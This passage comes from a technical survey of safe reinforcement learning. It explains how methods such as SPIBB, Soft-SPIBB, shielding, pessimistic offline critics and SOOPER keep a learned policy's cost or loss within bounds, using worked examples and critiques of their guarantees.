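Here ρ is a policy's expected return, the total reward of a run with later rewards counting for less. The margin ζ is the largest loss the designer accepts. If we define a new policy's cost as its loss compared with the baseline, ρ(π_b) − ρ(π), then ζ is the tolerance d, and the upper confidence bound on the cost must stay below it. The constraint is to follow the baseline, and the learner lifts it only where there are enough data.

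### Copying the baseline where counts are low

Laroche and colleagues call their algorithm SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. It measures uncertainty by counting.

1. It counts how often the dataset contains each action in each state. (A state is a situation the agent can be in.)
2. It marks a pair of state and action as uncertain if the count is below a threshold, N∧.
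3. It builds a model of the environment from the average rewards and the observed frequency of each next state.
4. It searches for the policy with the highest return in this model, but gives every uncertain action exactly the probability it had under the baseline.

In each state, the algorithm assigns the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated return. Since that return depends on what the policy does later in the run, the algorithm recomputes the estimates and repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

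Suppose a delivery robot is on either a dry path or an icy path, which are the two states, and chooses one of three speeds. For simplicity, each run ends after one choice. The threshold is 20.

| State | Speed | Baseline probability | Times tried | Average return | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | slow | 60% | 60 | 5 | 0% |
| Dry | medium | 30% | 30 | 7 | 90% |
| Dry | fast | 10% | 10 | 9 | 10% |
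| Icy | slow | 60% | 24 | 4 | 60% |
| Icy | medium | 30% | 12 | 6 | 30% |
| Icy | fast | 10% | 4 | 8 | 10% |

A learner that relied only on the averages would always drive fast, based on ten trials on the dry path and four on ice. On the dry path, SPIBB shifts the probability of slow driving to medium-speed driving, which raises the estimated return there from 6 to 7.2. On ice it changes nothing, because it can shift probability only between well-observed actions, and slow driving is the only one there.

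Copying the baseline also preserves its mistakes. If the four fast trips on ice had gone badly, SPIBB would still drive fast there one time in ten, because four trials are too few to justify a change in either direction. Laroche and colleagues therefore tested a looser variant that can drop an uncertain action that looks bad, but can never use an uncertain action more often than the baseline does. They could not prove a guarantee for this variant, but in their experiments it usually performed better and more safely than the original.

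### How much data the guarantee demands

For the stricter version, Laroche and colleagues prove that the new policy meets the condition above with

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) ) − G.

V_max is the largest possible size of a return, |X| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later, so roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead matter, which is 20 steps if γ = 0.95. G is the improvement over the baseline in the estimated model. The printed theorem has the logarithm outside the square root, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, put it inside, as the derivation requires.

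Leaving out G and solving for the threshold gives

N∧ = 32 V_max² · ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) / (ζ² (1 − γ)²).

Halving the accepted loss therefore quadruples the number of visits required. As in SafeOpt, a stricter δ adds few visits. The number of states matters much more, because the bound has to cover errors in the whole distribution over next states. This produces the factor 2^|X|, so the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states.

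Scholl and colleagues calculated the threshold for Wet Chicken, a standard test in which a boat earns more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. The test has 25 states and five actions, and returns lie between 0 and 80. For a margin of 8, they report that each state-action pair needs 1,832,114 visits. That figure corresponds to δ = 95%. With their intended δ = 5%, the formula gives about 2.07 million. A dataset with 2.07 million visits to each of the 125 pairs would contain more than 250 million steps.

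In the same paper, a threshold of 7 performed best on this river. At that threshold, the formula gives a margin of about 4,350 before subtracting G, although no policy can lose more than 80. The theorem is still true, but it guarantees nothing useful, so the case for SPIBB at such thresholds depends on experiments.

Later work has reduced the amount of data needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) lowers the threshold by using known relationships between the environment's probabilities. It also reports that the best general bound so far uses the inverse incomplete beta function, which also gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for accident counts. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) derive a bound that depends on how many state-action pairs reach the threshold rather than on the total number of states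 and actions. The number of pairs that reach it is small if the baseline keeps to a few familiar situations.

One algorithm changes the policy only in states where some action appears often enough in the data and looks at least as good as the baseline. Everywhere else, it outputs an explicit instruction to defer to whoever is in charge. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, it deferred more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method tested whose estimated value exceeded that of the doctors' existing practice. That estimate comes from past records rather than from patients treated under the new policy. Because the algorithm proposes so few changes, a doctor could review them before anyone used the policy, which is a practical advantage over a policy that changes everywhere.

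### Testing a whole policy at once

An older method applies the constraint once, to the entire policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user choose a minimum performance and a permitted failure probability δ. Their algorithm trains a candidate policy on part of the data and uses the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on its return. It proposes the candidate only if the bound is above the minimum, which can be set to the baseline's performance.

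It is difficult to estimate how much reward the candidate would have earned from runs in which the baseline chose the actions. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to runs that the candidate would have been more likely than the baseline to produce. Suppose each run has 20 steps, and at each step the baseline chooses between two actions at random while the candidate always chooses the first. Only about one recorded run in a million matches the candidate at every step. That run gets a weight of about a million, and all the others get zero. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the run. However, importance sampling doesn't need a model of the environment or a finite list of states, whereas SPIBB's theorem needs both.

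The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the user computes the bound. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls the algorithm "safe" when the bound needs no assumption beyond the basic description of the environment, and "semi-safe" when it also assumes, for example, that the average of the weighted returns follows a bell curve. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) objects that this assumption is false when there are few runs. Repeated rounds of improvement also weaken the guarantee. The 2015 paper limited the chance of accepting a bad policy over k rounds to 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected the limit to kδ. With δ = 5%, the chance of accepting a bad policy over ten rounds could be up to 50%.

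Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, criticise such tests for two reasons. A test of the whole policy accepts or rejects all its changes together, so one poorly understood state can block improvements in all the others. And if the test compares the worst case for the new policy with the best case for the old one, it can reject a guaranteed gain. In their example, both policies pass through an uncertain stage worth either +10 or −10, and the new policy earns 1 more at a stage that is fully understood. The new policy therefore earns 11 or −9 in total, and the old one 10 or −10. The test compares −9 with +10 and keeps the old policy, although the new one is better by 1 in either case.

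Their alternative, robust baseline regret, compares the two policies in the same environment each time:

maximise over π the minimum over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ],

where ξ ranges over every environment compatible with the data. The result can't be negative, because the baseline itself scores zero. But Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their approximation assumes that the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. In a battery-trading simulation, it improved on a simplified trading policy more than the alternatives did in most cases, though each result averages only five runs. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline sometimes takes every action, as in all their experiments, the assumption removes the uncertainty altogether and leaves ordinary optimisation.

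SPIBB can be seen as another approximation to this problem. It gives up the best possible policy so that the search runs about as fast as ordinary optimisation. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the learned policy abstain and uses the baseline in those cases. It then tests the combined policy as a whole, using separate data to compute a lower bound on its improvement.

### How SPIBB performed with small thresholds

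Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares, where a move goes in the requested direction 75% of the time. The baseline had a return of 0.4, and the best policy had a return of 0.6. They generated a random dataset, trained a policy on it with each method, and repeated this 100,000 times. They measured safety by the average return of the worst 1% of runs.

Ordinary optimisation beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs fell far below it, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent. The looser SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. The version with the guarantee did slightly worse, and fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and datasets of ten runs. High-confidence policy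 improvement was nearly safe but improved less. Its best setting was δ = 0.9, which under the original definition permits failure 90% of the time.

A method that maximised the worst-case return without using the baseline policy did worse than ordinary optimisation. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving towards the goal. SPIBB benefits from pessimism only because it can return to an acceptable baseline policy.

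How much SPIBB helps therefore depends on the baseline. In randomly generated environments with 50 states, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs when the baseline was close to optimal. When the baseline was little better than random choice, ordinary optimisation was both safer and better on average, and SPIBB lost reward on small datasets because it kept copying a bad policy. SPIBB also requires the baseline's action probabilities. In a grid test by Sharma and colleagues, its worst runs got worse when it estimated these from the data.

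The last experiment used a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, so visits to each state could not be counted exactly. The researchers replaced each count with a sum of similarities to recorded states and used a neural network to estimate returns. Over 300 training runs, the network without SPIBB performed worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average with thresholds of 1 or more, and on its worst 10% of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem does not cover neural networks. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends the guarantee to learned models of the environment, but the high-probability version requires a model with discrete internal states.

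### Small changes on weak evidence

A fixed threshold treats 19 visits like none and 20 like a million. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. In their version, Soft-SPIBB, the new policy must satisfy

Σ (over actions a) e(x, a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε

in every state x. The error e(x, a) shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so a given change uses up more of the budget where data are scarce.

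In the delivery robot example, e = 1/√N, with constants omitted, and the error budget is ε = 0.1. On the dry path, moving probability from slow to fast uses 0.129 + 0.316 = 0.445 of the error budget per unit, so the probability can shift by 22 percentage points, and the robot drives fast 32% of the time. On ice, the same change uses 0.704 per unit, so the shift is limited to 14 points, and fast driving rises from 10% to 24%. Soft-SPIBB thus more than doubles the use of an action tried four times on the icy path, where SPIBB left the policy unchanged.

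This extra freedom improved results in the experiments. With near-optimal baselines in the random environments, Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Its worst 0.1% of runs fell below the baseline only when the baseline was strongest and the dataset had fewer than 20 recorded runs, and then only slightly. On the helicopter task with 10,000 recorded steps, the ordinary network averaged 0.22, and its worst tenth of runs scored −1, the penalty for exceeding the speed limit. With their best settings, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both beat the baseline's average even in their worst tenth of runs.

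Nadjahi and colleagues also presented a proof of safety, which Scholl and colleagues showed to be invalid. The proof assumes that uncertainty grows on average by less than a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next, where γ is the discount factor. But if a state leads to n others with equal probability, each receives about 1/n of the visits, so its uncertainty is about √n times as large. With γ above 0.71, two successor states are enough to violate the assumption. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random environments from the original experiments, and for γ above 0.6 they found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held.

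They repaired the algorithm by requiring the new policy, in every state, to favour actions that did at least as well as the baseline on average in the recorded runs. If the returns used for each estimate are independent, the loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible size of a recorded return. To see how useful this guarantee is, they ran the repaired algorithm on Wet Chicken 10,000 times for each dataset size, with a baseline that earned 29.5. They compared it with DUIPI, an older method that subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value.

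| Steps of data | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, worst 1% | Same, with a variance-based bound | Guaranteed minimum for both | DUIPI, worst 1% | DUIPI, stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The best possible policy earns 43.1. Even after a million steps on a river with 25 states, the repaired algorithm had closed only a fifth of the gap when it used its original bound, and less than half when it used the tighter one. DUIPI did better, but its stated minimum assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and ignores correlations between them. No bound failed in any run, which suggests that the bounds were too loose.

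When Scholl and colleagues chose settings for performance alone, all the Soft-SPIBB versions did best with δ = 1, which means they had no confidence guarantee. In that comparison, methods that restricted the policy had the best worst-case results when data were scarce, while methods that subtracted a penalty from uncertain values had better average results. Restricting the policy is therefore a good practical safeguard, but a user who reports a confidence level with settings like these is claiming a guarantee that has no mathematical support.

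### Adding a limit on harm

Even a valid guarantee of this kind applies only to return, not to harm. Suppose the robot's new policy raises the average return from 6 to 7.2 before collision penalties, but adds one collision in every 500 runs, with a penalty of 100 points each. The average is still 7.0, so the policy counts as a safe improvement. The guarantee also doesn't account for how dangerous the baseline already was. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make this criticism of SPIBB and add a shield, a separate safety condition that forbids actions too likely to lead to disaster.

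Shields normally require an accurate model of the dangers. Galesloot and colleagues build one from the dataset, given a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and knowledge of which transitions are possible. They use Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around the probability of each transition, and divide the total permitted failure probability equally among the transitions. With 1,000 transitions and a total permitted failure probability of 10%, 100 visits to a state-action pair give an interval of ±22 percentage points. If a fall happened in 5% of those visits, its true probability could be as high as 27%.

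For each action, the method then computes the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. It uses the worst values within the intervals and assumes that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. The shield permits the action if this probability is above 1 − θ, which again means that the upper bound on risk is below the tolerance θ.

The shield also applies to the baseline. Any probability the baseline gave to forbidden actions is divided equally among the permitted ones, and SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline. If no action in a state passes, the shield permits the one closest to passing and any others nearly as good. The robot can still act, but the guarantee no longer holds in that state.

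Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and DUIPI with and without a shield in four simulated environments, with 1,000 runs per experiment. θ was 20% in three of them and 1% in the largest, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states and two ghosts. Shielding raised average and worst-case returns most when data were scarce, and the difference mostly disappeared with large datasets. In the maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

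These results measure harm only indirectly. Unsafe states carry a negative reward in all four environments, so the researchers treated a negative return as a sign of danger. The average return with the shield stayed above zero in three of the four. But a policy can enter unsafe states and still have a positive average return if its successful runs outweigh the accidents. Counting visits to unsafe states would have tested the shield directly.

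The guarantee also applies to each action separately. To keep the computation manageable, the shield does not count risk the agent has already taken. With θ = 20%, it can permit an action that has a 10% chance of immediate disaster if the agent could be perfectly safe afterwards. If the shield permits ten such actions and the agent takes them all, the chance of disaster is 65%.

With more data, the intervals narrow and the shield allows more actions. In some environments this made the shielded baseline worse, because it regained actions the shield had forbidden. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen θ for small datasets, where wide intervals made the shield stricter than θ alone would suggest.

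Neither SPIBB nor the shield restores a constraint once the policy is in use. If the environment drifts, the counts stay as high as before, even though they describe conditions that no longer exist.

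## Offline reinforcement learning: upper bounds on cost from a fixed dataset

SPIBB copies the old policy wherever data are scarce, which is sensible only if the old policy is acceptable, but many datasets record dangerous behaviour. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that imitated the recorded actions of four simulated robots with a speed limit. Its cost was between 4 and 19 times the permitted amount. A learner that has to be safer than its data must work out which recorded actions are dangerous and avoid them.

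As with the simulated helicopter, the learner cannot count visits to each state. Most methods instead train critics, neural networks that predict the total reward or cost that will follow an action. The constraint caps the expected total cost, and the learner may pursue reward freely only while the predicted cost is below the cap.

### Why the learner prefers actions it has misjudged

A critic's cost estimates can be right on average and still be too low for the action a learner picks, because the learner favors actions with low estimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates is then about 6.9 on average. With a cost cap of 10, the chosen action appears to have a margin of about 3 when it actually has none. For the same reason, the highest of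 several reward estimates is usually too high.

An online learner discovers such errors by trying the action, as Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, but an offline learner can't. The errors also spread, because a critic estimates the total cost of an action by adding the immediate cost to its own estimate for the next state. An underestimate in one state therefore lowers the estimates for every action that leads there.

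Guo and colleagues argue that errors in cost are more dangerous than errors in reward. If every reward estimate is 50 points too high, the learner still chooses the same action, because only the ranking matters. But the learner compares the cost estimate with a fixed cap, so underestimating every cost by the same amount can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

A larger dataset may not help. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) describes a machine that wears out in ten stages and an operator who decides at each stage whether to replace it. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even many years of records contain little data on badly worn machines.

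### Subtracting from reward, adding to cost

Online learners often add a bonus to uncertain actions so that they will try them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline pessimism as the reverse: the learner subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of uncertain actions, because it has no way to try them. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse an algorithm of this kind, pessimistic value iteration. It works backwards from the last step of a run and computes, for each action a in each state s,

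Q̂(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a).

The learner then picks the action with the highest Q̂. The penalty Γ must be valid, meaning that with a stated probability it is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action. For cost, the learner adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which gives an upper bound.

The benefit is easiest to see for a single choice. Let a* be the action that is truly best and â the one the algorithm picks. The true value of a* is at most Q̂(a*) + 2Γ(a*). The true value of â is at least Q̂(â), which is at least Q̂(a*) because the algorithm picked â. So the loss from picking â is at most 2Γ(a*). This bound depends only on how well the data cover the best action. Without the penalty, the bound would be Γ(a*) + Γ(â), and Γ(â) could be large because â might be an action that looked excellent after one lucky trial.

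For decisions over many steps, Jin and colleagues similarly prove that the loss depends only on how well the dataset covers the path that the best policy would take. A hospital can therefore learn the best treatment if its records include many patients who received it, even if the records cover bad treatments poorly. If the best treatment is missing from the records, no algorithm can reliably find it. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They assume only that the data come from the environment being studied, and nothing about coverage.

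The theorem requires a valid Γ. With neural networks, researchers usually replace Γ with something easier to compute, and the methods below differ in the substitute they use.

### DRCORL: asking several critics

Guo and colleagues measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of cost critics. Their method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a realistic sample in small steps, to reproduce the recorded actions. It then trains a smaller, faster policy, with a penalty for departing from this recorded behaviour. During training, it repeatedly computes an upper bound on the policy's cost,

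mean of the critics + k × standard deviation of the critics,

and compares it with the cost budget. The budget is the tolerance d, and k plays the part of β. The researchers used four critics and k = 2.

The next update optimizes for reward if the bound is clearly below the budget and reduces cost if it is clearly above. In between, the update combines the reward and cost directions, after removing from each any part that opposes the other. This middle zone initially extends 20% on either side of the budget and shrinks to nothing as training continues.

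Suppose the budget is 10 and five critics predict costs of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 for the current policy. The predictions have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on cost | 9 | 11 |
| Start of training (middle zone from 8 to 12) | combine both aims | combine both aims |
| End of training (no middle zone) | pursue reward | reduce cost |

At the start of training, the learner gives some weight to reward even when the bound is 11, which the strict rule would not allow. By the end, whether the learner relaxes the constraint depends only on the choice of k.

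The 2.3% error rate for a multiplier of 2 assumes a bell curve whose spread is known, but four critics give only a rough estimate of the spread. Even if the true cost behaved like a fifth critic drawn from the same bell curve, it would exceed the bound about one time in ten. The chance is higher if all the critics share an error, as networks trained on the same data can. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest critic's estimate instead of the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and describes this as a heuristic. This rule becomes more cautious as critics are added, because the highest of four estimates is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of fifty about 2.2.

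### What the DRCORL experiments tested

Guo and colleagues compared DRCORL with six other methods on the four robots, with a cost budget of 10. The table shows three of the six. BCQ-Lagrangian multiplies cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts it from reward, and CPQ, the method of Xu and colleagues, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Each cell gives the reward, scaled so that the best run in the dataset is 1, followed by the cost as a multiple of the budget.

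| Robot | Imitation | BCQ-Lagrangian | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (4.36) | 0.99 (8.40) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 (19.04) | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.71 (14.7) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.76 (12.14) | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker2D | 0.78 (5.38) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.74 (0.30) |

DRCORL was the only method that stayed within the budget on all four robots, though on Walker2D, BCQ-Lagrangian earned more reward at a lower cost. DRCORL also stayed within budgets of 10, 20 and 30.

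These results do not show how much the upper bound contributed, because the researchers never varied k or the number of critics, or compared DRCORL with a version that used only the mean. DRCORL also raises the cost estimates of actions the policy favours, which is a second form of pessimism, and the penalty for departing from recorded behaviour may help too.

The other test compared schedules for weakening that penalty. The schedule that gave the highest reward divided the penalty's original weight by the square root of the number of training rounds, so the weight had halved by the fourth round. This schedule relaxes a constraint based on the round number, regardless of what the critics predict.

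Nor does the paper's theory supply a confidence level for the bound. Its main theorem assumes that the dataset is diverse enough for accurate critics, the kind of assumption that Jin and colleagues avoided, and neither k nor the number of critics appears in it. Another result limits how far the new policy's cost can exceed that of the recorded behaviour. Leaving out one further term, the limit is

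c_max √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²,

where c_max is the highest cost per step, γ is the discount factor and ε measures how far the new policy may depart from the old. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 as in the experiments, and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 1,400, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100.

### Training the critic to overestimate

A different approach builds the pessimism into a single critic. It adapts conservative Q-learning, an offline method from 2020 that trains a reward critic to give low values to actions the policy favours but the data do not support. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, reversed the sign, so that their critic overestimates the probability of failure. If separate estimates are possible for every state and action, each training step moves the estimate for action a to

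ordinary estimate + α ( π(a) / π_D(a) − 1 ),

where π(a) is how often the policy picks the action, π_D(a) is how often it occurs in the data for that state, and α is a weight that the designer chooses.

The overestimate has no stated confidence level because this formula uses each action's share of the data, not its number of examples. If an action makes up 1% of the data and 50% of the policy's choices, the estimate rises by 49α, whether the data contain ten examples among a thousand or ten thousand among a million. A confidence bound would be about 32 times narrower with the larger dataset. The formula also lowers the estimate for actions that the policy picks less often than they appear in the data, so it is pessimistic about the policy's average risk but not about every action. A designer could make α large enough to cover the estimation error, but would first need to know how large that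 error is.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed their method for online learning. The agent draws an action from its policy and checks that the predicted risk is below a threshold. If it isn't, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the least risky one it has drawn. After each round of training, the threshold tightens if failures have become more frequent. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. One of those methods, which used an ensemble to measure uncertainty, also reached almost zero failures, but much later. Some failures occurred even with a permitted failure rate of zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

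CPQ applied the idea to fixed datasets. Xu and colleagues train a model to recognise unfamiliar actions, then raise the estimated cost of those actions above the cap. They aim for 1.5 times the cap in every task, so if the cap is 10, an unfamiliar action gets an estimated cost of about 15, whether its true cost is 0 or 100. CPQ then excludes future reward from any action whose estimated cost is above the cap.

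*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduces FASP, a method that scores each recorded action by the worst cost that follows within a set number of steps, with later costs counting for less. It marks the action as unsafe if the score is above a threshold. A generative model then produces more examples of unsafe and unfamiliar actions, and training raises their estimated cost and lowers their estimated reward. FASP requires only that the average cost estimate over these examples exceed a set level, so a very high estimate for one action can offset a low estimate for another. Tao and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty lifts every estimate above that level, but the required strength depends on the true cost, which is unknown.

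Over nine simulated tasks, FASP averaged 72% of the reward scale and 8% of the permitted cost. A competitor with slightly more reward, 74%, exceeded the cost limit by 11% on average. FASP depends heavily on how far it looks ahead. In this table, each cell again gives the reward and then the cost as a multiple of the limit:

| Robot | 1 step ahead | 6 steps ahead | 14 steps ahead | 32 steps ahead |
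|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.03 (2.40) | 1.00 (0.89) | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.53 (0.00) |
| Point robot | 0.97 (4.50) | 0.83 (1.13) | 0.86 (0.46) | 0.29 (0.03) |
| Ant | 1.21 (2.66) | 0.89 (1.22) | 0.83 (0.07) | 0.00 (0.00) |

Looking six steps ahead was enough for the car but not for the other two robots. The researchers learned this by running the finished policies in a simulator. With only the dataset, they would have had to guess whether six steps was enough.

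Comparisons between these methods also need caution, because their ranking depends on who ran the tests. On Hopper, CPQ had no cost in the tests by Guo and colleagues but 15 times the permitted cost in those by Tao and colleagues. On HalfCheetah, it had 14.7 times the permitted cost in Guo's tests but 0.71 times in Tao's. Different cost limits may explain part of this discrepancy.

### UNIQ: putting disagreement on a common scale

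A standard deviation of 0.5 among an ensemble's predictions may be large in one task and trivial in another, so a multiplier that works for one robot may fail for another. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) addresses this with conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to measure how large a model's errors usually are. UNIQ applies it to reward, not cost, but a cost critic has the same problem.

UNIQ holds out 20% of the dataset. For each held-out step, it compares the predicted value of the state with the reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. It then finds q̂, the error that 90% of these steps fall within, and divides the ensemble's disagreement by q̂. If the disagreement is 0.5 and q̂ is 2, the result is 0.25, and UNIQ values the state almost as optimistically as its settings allow. If the disagreement is still 0.5 but q̂ is 0.2, the result is 2.5, and UNIQ values the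 state at roughly the average value of the recorded actions.

Conformal theory guarantees that a new step drawn from the same data has an error below q̂ with probability at least 90%. Because this guarantee covers only one-step errors, it does not make the rescaled disagreement a 90% bound on value. Upadhyay describes q̂ as a scale factor "rather than a per-state conformal guarantee". A large error in long-term value can leave the one-step errors almost unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every value is 100 too high, each one-step error shifts by only 1. The guarantee also applies only to states like those in the dataset, and a new policy may visit others.

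UNIQ outscored IQL, the method it extends, on all nine simulated walking tasks, averaging 85.2 to IQL's 81.6. EDAC averaged 92.9, but it uses a much larger ensemble and, by Upadhyay's estimate, about ten times the memory.

The evidence that calibration caused the improvement is weak. On one Hopper task, UNIQ scored 59.3 with calibration and 16.1 without it, but the two versions also used different values of κ, the multiplier for a separate penalty on disagreement. When both used a κ of 1, the calibrated version scored only 13.7. The penalty uses the raw disagreement, which calibration does not change, so the designer still has to choose κ for each task. In a single run on each of four tasks, the full method averaged 59.4, and a version with one network at each level, which has no disagreement to measure, averaged 59.1.

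### Relaxed before anyone can check

SafeOpt uses a flight to check what it has just permitted before it permits anything more. An offline learner can't do this because it has only a fixed dataset. DRCORL made 2,050 updates in training and relied on the same records for every decision to pursue reward. It can restore the constraint during training if the upper bound on cost rises above the budget, but only the critics can raise that bound. It has no way to restore the constraint once the policy is in use.

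The updates also make the bound less reliable. Each one moves the policy towards actions that the critics rate well, including those they rate well by mistake. A bound that would hold for a policy fixed in advance may therefore fail for a policy fitted to the same critics. High-confidence policy improvement avoids this problem by testing the finished policy on separate data. Training the critics better does not fill gaps in the dataset. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), stopping the cost critic's training after a fifth of the usual steps raised violations only slightly, but the critic still had the whole dataset.

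Suppose the cautious operator in Chenreddy and Delage's example always replaced machines at stage five. The records would contain few breakdowns, and several critics might all predict a low cost for running machines to stage nine. The standard deviation of their predictions would then be small, and even a large k would hardly change the bound. An online learner could run one machine to stage six and observe the result, but an offline learner can't run that test before it produces a finished policy, which the operator may apply to the whole fleet on the first day.

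*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check during use, certifying each action that a separately trained policy proposes. This can catch the policy's mistakes, but a certifier trained on the same records has the same gaps. Guo and colleagues suggest giving the learner a simulator or a limited number of real runs to check the cost.

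## SOOPER: a learning race car that falls back on a cautious policy

Unlike an offline learner, a machine that keeps learning while it works can become cautious again when the risk rises. SOOPER, an algorithm for such machines, keeps a cautious policy ready and switches to it when further experimenting could be too risky. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, tested it on simulated robots and on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them.

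SOOPER calls the cautious policy the prior policy. It can come from a simulator or from recorded data, and like the baseline in SPIBB it is safe but earns little reward. The constraint is a cap d on the expected total cost of an episode, which is one drive from the start to the next reset. For the race car, the cost is the kinetic energy lost in collisions, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. The prior policy respects the cap, and the car may depart from that policy only while a pessimistic estimate of the total cost stays below d. SOOPER checks this at every step, whereas SPIBB fixes where to depart from the baseline once, before deployment.

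### The test at each step

SOOPER learns a model that predicts the machine's next state from its current state and action. After n episodes, the model has an estimate μ_n and an uncertainty σ_n. Every function that stays within β_nσ_n of the estimate counts as a plausible model. SafeOpt uses the same kind of band for a safety margin instead of the machine's motion.

At step t, the learned policy proposes an action a_t in state s_t. SOOPER computes a pessimistic cost Q(s_t, a_t) for taking this action once and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The car takes the proposed action only if

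cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s_t, a_t) < d,

where γ is the discount factor and the cost so far is discounted in the same way. If the test fails, the prior policy takes over until the episode ends. The next episode starts with the learned policy again.

Suppose the budget is 25 and costs are not discounted. The car has already accumulated a cost of 10. If the pessimistic future cost is 12, the total is 22, so the car takes the learned action. If the pessimistic future cost is 18, the total is 28, so the prior policy takes over.

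The car can still stay within its budget after a total of 28, because it never takes the action that produced this figure, and the previous test left enough of the budget for switching to the prior policy. Suppose that one step earlier the car had spent 8 and was considering an action with a pessimistic cost of 15, made up of 2 for the action itself and 13 for following the prior policy afterwards. The total of 23 passed. The action did cost 2, so the car has now spent 10 and can return to the prior policy for another 13, which again makes 23. Each test that passes therefore leaves enough of the budget to switch at the next step. This holds on average but not in every episode, because random disturbances can make switching cost more than expected.

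This design needs a bound only on the prior policy's cost after one unfamiliar action, so nobody has to show that the whole learned policy is safe. The car can enter places that the prior policy would avoid, provided it can still leave them without exceeding its cost limit.

### A penalty in place of the worst model

Ideally, Q would be the highest expected cost under any plausible model. But there are infinitely many plausible models, and searching them for the worst one is intractable. SOOPER simulates only the average model, μ_n, and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

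Q(s, a) = expected sum of γᵗ ( c(s_t, a_t) + λ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ).

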